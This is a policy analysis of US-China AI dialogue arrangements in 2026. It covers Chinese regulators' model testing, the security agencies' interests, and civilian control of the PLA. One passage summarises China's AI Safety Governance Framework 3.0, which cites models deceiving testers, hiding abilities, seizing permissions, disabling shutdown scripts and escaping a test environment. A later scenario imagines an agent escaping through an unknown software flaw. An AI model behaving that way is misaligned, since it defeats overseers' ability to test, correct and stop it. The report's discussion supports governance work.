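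If the round did slip, China's agencies may not have been the cause. BigGo Finance also reported that Washington tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips just before the summit, the kind of timing Xiao had advised both governments to avoid. Trade disputes can disrupt an AI dialogue held under the trade mechanism, and the tariff truce runs out on 10 January 2027 unless the two sides extend it again.

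### Who leads on the Chinese side?

He Lifeng is the political lead, as MOFCOM has stated in writing. Sheehan had expected this before the September exchange because He Lifeng was already Bessent's usual counterpart. It is much less clear which agency prepares China's position and would run expert meetings.

The MFA seems to have lost this job, or never to have had it in 2026. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the ministry when the dialogue would first meet under the new arrangement and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning, the spokesperson, suggested asking the "competent" Chinese department. Chinese diplomats deflect many questions this way, and Mao did not say which department was competent, so the answer would mean little by itself. But it came less than two weeks after MOFCOM had described the dialogue as part of the trade talks, and it came from the ministry that had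 led in Geneva and had announced the dialogue in May. The simplest reading is that the MFA regards the dialogue as another department's responsibility.

Sheehan, writing between the May summit and the September exchange, suggested choosing counterparts by subject.

| Subject of the talks | Best Chinese counterpart, in Sheehan's view | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing and standards for frontier models | CAC and the bodies under it | Mostly domestic, with little experience of technical talks with foreign officials |
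| AI policy as a whole | NDRC | Its role as coordinator is informal and hard to observe |
| Where the science is going, and long-term effects | MOST | Has had only an indirect part in regulation since 2023 |
| Practical applications and industry standards | MIIT | Supports the CAC's binding rules rather than leading on them |
| International governance | MFA and the Party's foreign affairs commission | The MFA does not regulate models at home |

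Sheehan preferred the NDRC to lead the delegation because of its coordinating role and He Lifeng's long ties to it. The NDRC also has connections to Ding Xuexiang and Premier Li Qiang, though Sheehan admits not knowing what those connections mean in practice. The CAC knows about testing, but it seemed to Sheehan better suited to leading a working group than the whole delegation.

Sheehan's second choice was the MFA's Department of Arms Control, which coordinates AI matters within the ministry and whose head has the title "coordinator for AI affairs". Sheehan thought it would be better than the department that led in Geneva. AI is at least part of its officials' job, and they would still be there after a change in relations with Washington. But like the rest of the MFA, the department lacks authority over other agencies.

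Sheehan describes a wider pattern in which Chinese officials who are good at dealing with Americans tend to lack power at home, while powerful officials tend to lack the experience or inclination to deal with Americans. He Lifeng is a partial exception. As a vice premier and Politburo member whose job includes negotiating with Americans, he is a stronger lead than the department that went to Geneva. He Lifeng can take a question about AI to the leadership faster than a diplomat could, but he cannot settle it alone because he commands neither the CAC nor the armed forces.

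Neither of Sheehan's candidates has visibly received the job, and the September texts suggest a third, MOFCOM. It runs much of the business around the trade talks and speaks for them in public, but it was absent in Geneva and has no obvious expertise in judging whether a model is dangerous. One plausible arrangement, though this is a guess, is that MOFCOM would handle the invitations and schedule and the NDRC the substance, with the CAC taking part whenever testing came up. The finance ministry, which Sheehan considered as a possible co-lead because of Liao Min's early role, could still have a part.

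The trade setting does have one advantage, which is that its teams meet regularly. They have held eight rounds of consultations since the start of 2025, whereas the diplomats held only one AI meeting. Officials who see each other every few months can return to a question they failed to settle, and can add an AI expert to the delegation without first creating a new institution.

### The American side

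Washington has also changed who leads its side. Sheehan does not list Treasury among the departments at Geneva, but the Treasury secretary now runs the dialogue. The secretary has access to Trump and an established relationship with He Lifeng, but little authority over AI.

The US government's expertise in testing models is in the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which examines advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Bessent told CNBC in May that everything the companies had done with the government was voluntary. An American delegation could therefore explain how the government tests a model for dangerous skills, but while testing is voluntary it could not promise that every American company would take part. The National Security Council, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies have authority over security, and they would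 have to decide what the United States could reveal about a serious incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted two days before the Shenzhen summit that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel.

Sheehan declined to predict the rest of the American team because its roles seemed "very much up in the air", and imagined somebody in China writing the same guide about the American side. The CAC's testing experts would have much more to discuss with CAISI than with Treasury officials, so China may have little reason to choose its own delegation until it knows who will represent the United States.

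## What do the internet regulator, police and intelligence service count as AI risk?

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the police and the intelligence service all treat AI as a security matter, but they focus on different threats. The CAC was first concerned with political speech and has since added cyberattacks, the spread of weapons knowledge and loss of control over AI. The police deal mostly with crime and poorly protected computer systems. The intelligence service looks for foreign spies, and it may also have the most to gain of the three from a model that can find flaws in others' software.

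### Content security

The CAC uses "content security" to mean keeping what computers write or recommend within the Party's limits on political speech. This concern predates chatbots, because Chinese censorship relied on editors and website owners whom officials could hold responsible, and recommendation software took over much of their work. The CAC responded with rules for recommendation algorithms, and later for deepfakes and generative AI. Sheehan says the rules' core purpose was to stop AI from disrupting existing controls on online content. The CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, as the Asia Society's analysts point out.

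To register a large model for public use, a company runs its own tests on the model and files a safety assessment through the CAC's local office. Officials may then test the model directly. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that officials were putting batches of questions to models from firms such as ByteDance and Alibaba.

The pass marks come from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. Its chair, Wang Jingtao, is a deputy director of the CAC, according to a conference agenda from SESEC (2026), a European office that tracks Chinese standards. TC260's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024) set three main tests of a model's answers.

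| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions covering 31 listed risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The list of risks starts with political offences, such as inciting people to overthrow the state, followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights. The third test uses questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups to stop a company from passing with a model that refuses to discuss politics at all.

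Under this system, the CAC can keep a model off the public market until it passes, a power that American agencies lack. But the tests assess a model's answers, and frontier AI risk depends more on its capabilities. A chatbot could get full marks and still be able to break into a power company's network. In the same 2024 document, TC260 told companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for help with malware and with biological or chemical weapons, but it set no pass mark for any of these dangers.

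In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on TC260's latest guidance, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said that China still needed regular professional testing to find contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and to check the strength of models' safeguards. Another official said the plan was for companies to assess themselves, third parties to check the results and regulators to carry out spot checks.

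### How the CAC's list of dangers grew

The CAC has looked well beyond political content since about 2024. Sheehan says its concerns include psychological harm, cyberattacks that use AI, and the practical risks of agents. The clearest record of the change is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework*. The committee has published a new version every September since 2024.

The first version of the framework already included the misuse of "dual-use" technology, which has civilian and military applications. It also listed the risk of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future, but in the table of risks in DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), that risk comes last among the ethical risks, after discrimination and challenges to the traditional social order.

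Version 2.0, published on 15 September 2025, gave it more weight. The CAC guided the work, and TC260 released the text jointly with CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre. According to the CAC's announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, CNCERT/CC brought together AI institutions, research institutes and companies to draft it. The acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). The framework therefore reflects a fairly wide range of expert opinion, though one regulator guided the work.

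It sorts nearly thirty risks into three categories.

- Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as biased training data or a model that invents facts.
- Application risks come from using it, as when a criminal makes a deepfake.
- Derivative risks are wider effects on society, including lost jobs and heavy demand for energy.

The third category was new, as was a scale with five levels of risk, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The levels are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. A system's level depends on what people use it for, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. Presumably, a model that drafts letters for one office would score low, and the same model would score much higher if it ran part of a national power grid.

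Sheehan and Singer call the scale high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". The drafters want the regulators for each sector to adapt it, which is sensible because a hospital and a power station can fail in different ways. But adapting it could leave several agencies using the same five labels for different dangers. An incident channel that promised warnings of "major" events would have the same problem, because agencies could mean different things by "major".

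### Loss of control and weapons in version 2.0

Version 2.0 contains a principle on loss of control and some proposed safeguards. Its appendix on trustworthy AI opens with the demand that humans keep the final say at critical stages of an AI system's operation. For extreme situations, version 2.0 suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control", meaning ways of stopping a system quickly, which help only if the system cannot get round them.

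The passage on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons uses similar language for a different danger. It warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to such weapons and to missiles, meaning that people might misuse AI to get dangerous knowledge. An American negotiator who searched the English text for "loss of control" would find both uses, and could easily overestimate how much of the text is about models escaping their operators.

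The drafters worry that terrorists could obtain this knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while answering a question. One remedy they propose is to keep sensitive material on weapons out of the training data. That would help prevent a model from memorising the material, but would do little to stop it from finding the material online.

According to Sheehan and Singer, Version 2.0 also contained the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Criminals could retrain such a model for their own purposes, and a flaw in it could spread to every product built on it. Version 2.0 proposed assessing more carefully how flaws spread, a remedy Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. China's leading developers release many of their models with open weights, so stronger limits would be expensive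 for them.

Foreign readers disagree about how much weight to give the framework. It could be diplomacy, since it is voluntary, comes with an official English translation, and mentions building consensus among governments. Sheehan and Singer think its main audience is at home, because TC260 released it at a domestic cybersecurity event and had quickly turned the first version into a plan for technical standards. Their argument about the audience is convincing, but it is less clear that the leadership shares the drafters' priorities. Sheehan and Singer themselves expect political content to remain the CAC's first concern. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control linked to human-level AI as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon.

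### What TC260 has done since

Within ten days, TC260 began turning version 2.0 into standards by inviting organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading risks. It also published guidelines for responding to AI emergencies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reported the guidelines and a revision of China's Cybersecurity Law that mentioned AI but added no legal duties. In this period the standards committee did more of the detailed work than the legislature.

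In spring 2026 the committee set up a working group on AI security, known as WG9. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the research bodies that test models. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* puts WG9's membership at 89 organisations, including the Chinese branches of Microsoft, Dell and Siemens. More than 350 people attended the group's second full meeting, on 12 and 13 May, where it discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). With so many participants, including foreign companies, WG9 is far easier for outsiders to follow than the work of the police or intelligence service.

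TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes much further on loss of control. It appeared on 14 September 2026, six days before the first round of the new US-China dialogue. Its preface raises the question of whether AI that improves itself could develop faster than people can foresee or control. It also describes models that deceive their testers, hide their abilities or take system permissions that nobody gave them. One box mentions models that disabled their own shutdown scripts. The framework also cites a model that broke out of its test environment and into a real outside system to improve its score, probably the Hugging Face episode that Xiao cited. Safety researchers in America and Europe discuss these same dangers, and the framework treats them as having already happened in some form.

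However, the same document calls innovation the "first priority", and its supply-chain risks include countries using export controls to cut others off from chips and software. At Geneva, China's delegates complained about American chip controls. They could now cite their own framework to present that complaint as an AI safety issue.

Version 3.0 isn't mandatory either, though the law professor Wen Yuheng, in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), expected regulators to use it as a benchmark. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists two CAC research bodies among the drafters, along with unnamed institutes and companies, but doesn't mention the police or the intelligence service. Some of their experts may have taken part, but the framework is good evidence only of what the CAC and the specialists who work with it think.

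### The police and network security

The police ministry (MPS) approaches AI through its existing responsibility for computer networks. Its 11th Bureau runs the "graded protection" system, under which organisations sort their computer systems into five grades by the damage a failure would cause. Organisations must register systems in the second grade and above with the police, and systems in the third grade need a security test every year. A hospital that installs an AI model on its own servers may therefore have to satisfy the police about the servers even if the CAC has already approved the model.

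The police also investigate people who misuse AI. In 2023, officers in Gansu province detained a man for using ChatGPT to invent news of a fatal train crash, and police in Hangzhou arrested four people for using it to help develop ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The first case was about forbidden speech, while the second would be an ordinary crime in the United States too. Bessent's proposed protocol is aimed at misuse of the second kind.

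The Asia Society's analysts see the MPS paying more attention to weaknesses in AI systems, where its authority overlaps with the CAC's. The ministry would probably readily accept an agreement on criminal misuse, because it could continue its present work with some foreign help. An agreement on loss of control would be less familiar, because if a model escaped without a criminal behind it, the police would have to secure a network but would have no suspect to arrest.

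### The intelligence service and software flaws

The intelligence service, the MSS, has warned the public about AI since it opened an account on the social network WeChat in 2023. In August 2025 it warned of "data poisoning", or planting false material in training data. It cited research in which making 0.01% of the training text false raised a model's harmful output by 11.2%. The MSS has also told people not to put secret documents into AI tools. Most of the dangers it describes in these posts come from people, often foreigners, who steal data or tamper with systems. The posts are meant to make citizens careful, so they are weak evidence of what the MSS tells Xi.

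There is better evidence that the MSS is interested in software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an intruder into a system. A flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about is especially valuable to a spy, because no fix exists. The MSS runs one of China's national vulnerability databases through its China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. In 2017, the security company Recorded Future found that this database usually published flaws faster than its American equivalent, but took unusually long over some of the most dangerous ones. When the company checked again a few months later, someone had changed almost all of the suspicious publication dates.

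In 2021 the MIIT, the CAC and the MPS jointly issued rules that let the state learn of such flaws earlier. A company that learns of a vulnerability in its own product must report it to an MIIT platform within 48 hours, whether or not a fix is ready. The platform passes the report to a police notification centre and to CNCERT/CC. The rules also encourage independent researchers to send their discoveries to several official databases, including the one the MSS runs.

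*Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, found that CNCERT/CC made vulnerability reports available to partners including the MSS's Beijing bureau and a security firm with links to PLA hacking. CNCERT/CC is the response centre that helped write version 2.0 of the safety framework. It does real defensive work, but the information it collects can also help an attacker.

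Companies have reason to take the rules seriously. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used worldwide, and told the volunteers who maintain it. The MIIT suspended Alibaba Cloud from a security partnership for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws and that the new rules were a likely reason, but it inferred this link from timing. In the closest thing to a traced case, which is older, an iPhone exploit that a Chinese researcher had demonstrated at a hacking contest in 2018 was used against Uyghurs before Apple repaired the flaw.

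### Why the MSS might not want to warn Washington

AI makes this conflict of interest worse because models can now search software for flaws quickly and at low cost. Suppose a Chinese company's agent escapes from a test by using an unknown flaw in software that runs data centres in both countries, and the CAC wants to warn Washington. The most useful warning would identify the flaw, so that American companies could fix it before the agent reached them. But the software's maker would then fix it everywhere, and the MSS would lose a way into foreign systems.

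The MSS could argue for a vaguer warning, limited to the fact that an agent had escaped and the internet addresses it was using. Americans could block those addresses for a while, but the agent could move to others. The MSS could also cite the 2021 rules, which forbid organisations and individuals to disclose an unpublished flaw to anyone abroad except the product's maker. A Chinese laboratory could tell Microsoft, but not the American testing centre CAISI, about a flaw in Windows. The Chinese government could presumably make an exception for itself, though somebody would have to approve it.

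The United States has a similar problem. Its government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret for intelligence work, and sometimes chooses secrecy. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, might be as reluctant as the MSS to explain over the incident channel how an AI agent escaped.

### Why the security agencies might favour limits

There is a good case that these agencies would support limits on frontier AI. Chinese hospitals, banks and ministries, which the security agencies have to protect, depend on much of the same software as American ones. Version 3.0 warns that defences built on fixed rules and known attack patterns could fail structurally against AI. It also describes agents that launch attacks on their own while pursuing a legitimate task, which in severe cases could cause widespread incidents without warning. Such attacks would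 not help an intelligence service, because it would not have ordered them and could not stop them.

The Party fears losing control at home, and Sheehan and Singer observe that AI beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control. The government already tests whether chatbots discuss its history correctly, so it is unlikely to be relaxed about an agent that disables its own off switch. The CAC's old concern with speech may therefore also make it more receptive to the newer concern with control, although someone still has to persuade the leadership that such agents are likely.

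Secret software flaws could become less valuable to intelligence services. If many models can find the same flaw, a service that keeps it secret has to expect criminals and rival governments to find it soon too, which makes repairing it more attractive. This depends on how often different models find the same flaws and how quickly defenders can repair them. A service with better models than its rivals may still prefer to keep its discoveries secret.

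This case supports limits at home more strongly than disclosure abroad. The MSS could support mandatory tests for Chinese models, and even a joint statement against criminal misuse, while objecting to any warning that revealed a flaw it could exploit. The CAC could not overrule the MSS, so the disagreement would probably go up to Cai Qi, who might have only a few hours to decide what China could tell Washington.

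## Can civilian negotiators commit the Chinese military?

The Ministry of State Security is part of the State Council, but the armed forces are not, and only Xi can commit them. He Lifeng, who leads China's side of the AI dialogue, can make a promise about military AI only if Xi has approved it, and the promise has no effect in the PLA until Xi issues it as an order.

### Who commands the PLA

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the Communist Party's army. Its orders go from the Central Military Commission (CMC) through a Joint Staff Department to five theatre commands, each of which directs operations in one region. Formally, the Party and the state each have a CMC. Li (2026), in *China Ousts 4 More Senior Military Commanders In Widening Purges*, explains that the two share the same members and that the Party's commission holds the real power. Under the Party's "chairman responsibility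 system", Xi has the final say on every military question.

The defence ministry is less important than its name suggests. The minister commands no troops, and the ministry mostly handles meetings with foreign armed forces and statements to the press. Dong Jun, who became minister in December 2023, did not get the seat on the CMC that earlier ministers usually held.

Civilian regulators have no power over the PLA. China's Cybersecurity Law and Data Security Law both leave the rules for military networks and data to the Central Military Commission. The Cyberspace Administration of China can stop Alibaba from offering a chatbot to the public, but it has no say over a PLA institute that downloads one of Alibaba's open-weight models and retrains it to pick out ships in satellite images.

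A negotiator's promise therefore has to reach Xi as leader of the Party, and he then has to pass it to the military as chairman of the CMC. In the past a second civilian could sometimes help, because the leader's expected successor was a vice-chair of the commission, as Hu Jintao was from 1999 and Xi from 2010, but the commission has no such vice-chair now.

### The satellite and the stealth fighter

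Twice in the Hu Jintao years, the PLA tested a major weapon and Chinese civilians seemed not to know about it.

On 11 January 2007 a PLA missile destroyed an old Chinese weather satellite about 860 kilometres above the Earth, leaving more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. The US government made the test public a week later. China's foreign ministry did not confirm it until 23 January, and in the meantime its diplomats had nothing to tell the governments that complained. Stephen Hadley, the US national security adviser, questioned, in comments to the *New York Times*, how high in the Chinese government anyone had known of the test and approved it. In *China's Space Odyssey*, Bates Gill and Martin Kleiber (2007) argued that the military had probably not consulted other important parts of the government, including the foreign ministry.

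Exactly four years later, the J-20 stealth fighter made its first flight while Robert Gates, then the US defence secretary, was in Beijing to improve military relations. Gates asked Hu about it a few hours later. In his memoir *Duty* (2014), Gates writes that Hu turned to the officers in the room and asked if it was true. After a hurried discussion, Hu replied that the flight had been a scientific test unrelated to the visit. Gates told reporters that the civilian leaders had seemed surprised, and a few days later in Tokyo he spoke of signs of a "disconnect" between them and the military.

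The other reading is that the ignorance was partial or feigned. Hu chaired the CMC, and the satellite test came after earlier launches of the same missile, so he almost certainly knew about the programme. American officials at the time assumed that he did, but that he perhaps didn't know the date of the test. Foreign ministry officials may also have known what had happened and stayed silent while they waited for approved wording. The J-20 was even less of a secret, since photographs of it on the runway in Chengdu had been on Chinese websites for about two weeks. Hu also had a motive to pretend. Gates had predicted in 2009 that China would have no such aircraft by 2020, and by acting surprised Hu could let the flight embarrass his guest without having to defend it.

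In both cases, it seems most likely that Hu knew about the weapons and had approved their development, but that nobody had told him the day of the test or considered how foreigners would react. This does not show that the PLA makes its own foreign policy.

Xi has a much firmer grip on the generals than Hu had, and in 2016 he broke up the general departments that stood between the CMC and the troops. But the problem may remain. After a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States in early 2023, President Biden said publicly that Xi had not known where it was, though Biden may have been wrong about what Xi knew. The Chinese side declined a call from Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, to his Chinese counterpart on the day the US Air Force shot the balloon down.

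For an AI incident channel, what the diplomats could say matters more than what Hu knew. If a PLA system is at fault and an official from the CAC or the foreign ministry answers the phone, that official may know no more than the diplomats did in January 2007, and an explanation twelve days later would be useless.

### What the PLA wants from AI

PLA strategists expect "intelligentised" warfare, in which software and uncrewed weapons do much of the searching, deciding and shooting. China's 2019 defence white paper described this kind of war as "on the horizon", and Xi promised the Party congress in 2022 that China would develop uncrewed and intelligent forces faster.

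The PLA's actual purchases are more mundane. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy studied 343 AI-related contracts from 2020 and estimated that the PLA was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on such equipment. It was buying drones, systems that predict when a machine will need repair, software that sorts surveillance data, and tools for jamming an enemy's signals. General-purpose models came later. Reuters reported in October 2025 that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had appeared in about a dozen PLA tenders that year. It also described a DeepSeek-based system at Xi'an Technological University, whose developers said it could assess 10,000 battlefield situations in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for a team of human planners. That comparison measures speed and gives little evidence of the assessments' quality.

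The PLA has a particular reason to want software that helps officers make decisions. It has not fought a war since 1979, and for about a decade its own newspapers have complained of the "five incapables", meaning officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. A program that suggests a plan could make up for some of that inexperience, so an agreement restricting such programs would be a greater loss to the PLA than to an army with many experienced commanders.

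### What PLA writers fear

Chinese officers and defence researchers have written a good deal about what could go wrong with military AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles and found that their writers doubted whether the PLA could trust the systems it was developing. They worried about a shortage of good military data, models whose reasoning nobody could explain, and networks that an enemy could jam or hack. They also thought the PLA was poor at testing. For example, a target-recognition program trained on Chinese exercises might work well until it met an opponent who used decoys the exercises had never included.

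These are not official positions, and some authors work in laboratories that would be paid to fix the problems they describe. Still, an officer who thinks a weapon may fail in battle has a practical reason to want it tested thoroughly, regardless of his views on the United States.

Fear of losing command also appears in PLA writing, mixed with acceptance. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) cites Chen Hanghui of the PLA's Army Command College, who expected combat to become too fast for the human brain, forcing people to hand most decisions to machines. Chen presented this more as the likely course of war than as a danger to prevent. Yuan Yi, Ma Ye and Yue Shiguang sounded more worried in July 2025, when they wrote in the *PLA Daily* that faulty humanoid robots could kill indiscriminately or by accident. They wanted such robots to obey people and be able to stop an excessive use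 of force in time.

The Party should find this argument persuasive for its own reasons. Most PLA units have a political commissar alongside the commander so that the Party can supervise the unit. Neither the commissar nor the commander could supervise a weapon that chose its own targets.

PLA thinking on escalation is less reassuring. Beijing Bulletin's *China reduces its footprint at Shangri-La Dialogue* (2026) cites the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimate that China has 620 nuclear warheads. That is far fewer than the United States has, so Chinese planners fear a surprise attack that would destroy most of them. In *Fear of false negatives* (2018), Lora Saalman found that Chinese experts therefore worried more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm. Commanders with that fear want faster and more sensitive warning systems, which AI can provide. Such systems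 could produce more false alarms and leave less time to check them.

China's diplomats have kept the PLA free to experiment. In a 2022 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, China proposed banning only "unacceptable" ones, which it gave five basic characteristics: they are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout their mission, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn to do more than people expected. Few armies would want a weapon with all five. On a strict reading, which requires all five, a drone that hunted people by itself but had an off switch would not be banned. At conferences on military AI, China endorsed a general call for responsible use in The Hague in 2023 but did not join the more detailed document adopted in Seoul a year later.

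### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

China's clearest commitment on military AI dates from 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima. The White House account says they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed to consider the risks of military AI carefully and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's account included the same commitment, so neither government can easily deny it. In mid-2026 the Asia Society's analysts still called it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

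The statement probably required the PLA to give up very little. China has long said that it would never use nuclear weapons first. The Party has always reserved the decision to launch them for its top leaders, and no Chinese leader is likely to want to share that power with a computer.

The wording covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it, which leaves a large gap. The Pentagon's annual reports on China describe a PLA effort to be able to fire back once its sensors detect incoming missiles, before they land. Xi might then have a few minutes to decide, using an AI assessment of satellite and radar data. If the assessment was wrong and Xi ordered a launch, China would still have kept its commitment because a human controlled the decision. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review went further for American forces, promising to keep a human in the loop for actions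 critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use, and China has published no equivalent.

The statement also didn't improve contact between the two militaries. China had already suspended nuclear arms control talks that July. Three days after the Lima meeting, Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, reported that Dong Jun had refused to see Austin, the first such breakdown in a year. China blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. Xi could make a promise about nuclear command, but the officers who might have worked out its details weren't meeting the Americans.

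### What Bessent said after Shenzhen

The understanding on military AI from the Shenzhen summit two years later is broader than the Lima statement but much less solid. Bessent described it on CNBC the day after Trump and Xi met. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", in addition to his wider remark about humans taking part in any military decision. He said the two countries' competition over AI would not affect the agreement, and he also called some Chinese models "dangerous" in the same interview.

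No written statement contains it. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports Xi saying that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account presents this as Xi's view of what both countries should do. It does not mention weapons, the armed forces or military decisions.

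| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Biden and Xi | Trump and Xi |
| What humans must control | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Any military decision, or only major operations |
| American source | White House account of the meeting | Bessent's television interview |
| Official Chinese account | Contains the commitment | Contains only Xi's general remark about human control |

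Bessent may have accurately reported something Xi said that Beijing preferred not to publish. Or Xi may have made his usual remark about human control, and the Americans understood it as a promise about war. The second explanation fits the published record slightly better, because China had opportunities to repeat the military version and did not. But this is weak evidence, because Chinese summaries of such meetings leave out a great deal.

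Even if Xi did agree, PLA staff officers would have trouble turning Bessent's words into instructions. If a program proposes forty targets and an officer approves them all in a minute, a human has taken part in the decision. If a commander orders a blockade in the morning and lets software choose which ships to fire on in the afternoon, a human has launched the operation, so the narrower version would permit that too. The headline on Udinmwen's report narrowed the rule further, to major military strikes, which shows how freely people can interpret an unwritten agreement.

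The American side has a similar difficulty. Bessent runs the Treasury and has no authority over the Pentagon. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which lets a commander decide that some weapons don't need human approval for each shot. If humans had to take part in every military decision, both armed forces would have to change their practice, and neither has announced that it will.

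### What the purges have changed

Xi has removed so many senior officers that the CMC hardly exists as a committee. It had seven members after the 2022 Party congress. On 28 August 2026 the legislature dismissed Zhang Youxia, who had been second only to Xi, and Liu Zhenli, who had led the Joint Staff Department. That left two active members, one of them Xi, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). The other, General Zhang Shengmin, joined the Politburo in October. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) notes that he also oversees military discipline. The removals extend below the CMC. Li cites a February estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that more than 100 senior commanders had probably lost their positions since 2022.

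The purges ought to make it easier for Xi to impose an AI agreement on the PLA. A general who opposed it would have few allies and would know that he could be purged too. But nobody has shown that generals were blocking such an agreement, and the purges have probably made two other problems worse.

One difficulty is finding officers who will talk to Americans. Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli were among the PLA's most important contacts with Washington. Liu spoke by video with General Charles Brown, the top American officer, in December 2023, after more than a year without contact at that level. In August 2024 Zhang met Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, a type of meeting that had become very rare. In January 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a briefing for senior officers had accused Zhang of leaking nuclear secrets to the United States. Beijing has not made that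 accusation public, and it may be false, but any officer who heard it would hesitate to discuss a weapon's weaknesses with an American.

China's delegations to the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual defence conference in Singapore, have also become more junior. Dong Jun attended in 2024. A rear admiral from the National Defence University led the group in 2025, and in 2026 China sent Major General Meng Xiangqing, a professor at the same university, with a retired diplomat. Beijing Bulletin suggests that senior figures may not want to attend, or may not be allowed to, now that two former defence ministers have received suspended death sentences. The article is openly hostile to China, and Beijing has disliked the conference for years, so the purges are only one possible reason.

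The other problem is that officers may be afraid to report bad news. Many of the investigations concern weapons purchases, and Li Shangfu, one of the two sentenced ministers, used to run the department that buys weapons. An officer who reports that an expensive AI system cannot tell a fishing boat from a patrol ship risks drawing attention to whoever approved the contract, possibly himself. Officers without a secure position have even more to lose. CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) found that newly promoted generals have taken over key commands, but acting or unconfirmed officers appear to fill many other senior posts.

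The investigations could also make reporting more honest, if they punish people for hiding defects rather than for having them. Corrupt officers had their own reasons to hide faulty equipment, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that American intelligence had heard of Chinese missiles filled with water instead of fuel. But officers would need to believe that they can admit a mistake and survive, and the number of dismissals makes this hard to believe in 2026.

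The purges may also make AI for planning battles more attractive to the PLA, because its top command now has even less combat experience. Li points out that Zhang and Liu were among the few serving generals who had seen combat, Zhang in the 1979 war with Vietnam and Liu in the border fighting of the 1980s.

### Military contacts with the United States

The Chinese and U.S. militaries are talking again, mostly through mid-level officers and officials. In November 2026 they held two sets of meetings where either side could have raised AI.

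The Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group held its fourth session in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that the delegations were led by Cynthia Carras, a Pentagon official responsible for China, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei, deputy director of a bureau in the PLA's office for foreign military relations. They discussed additional channels for managing a crisis and faster ways to communicate. Chen Xi, the Chinese defence ministry's spokesperson, said the talks were meant to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation. When a reporter asked whether the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, and the American commander in the Pacific would soon visit China, Chen neither confirmed nor denied it.

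Chinese and U.S. naval officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, overlapping with the Trump-Xi summit. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026) says they reviewed how well both sides had followed their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, and discussed ways to improve safety.

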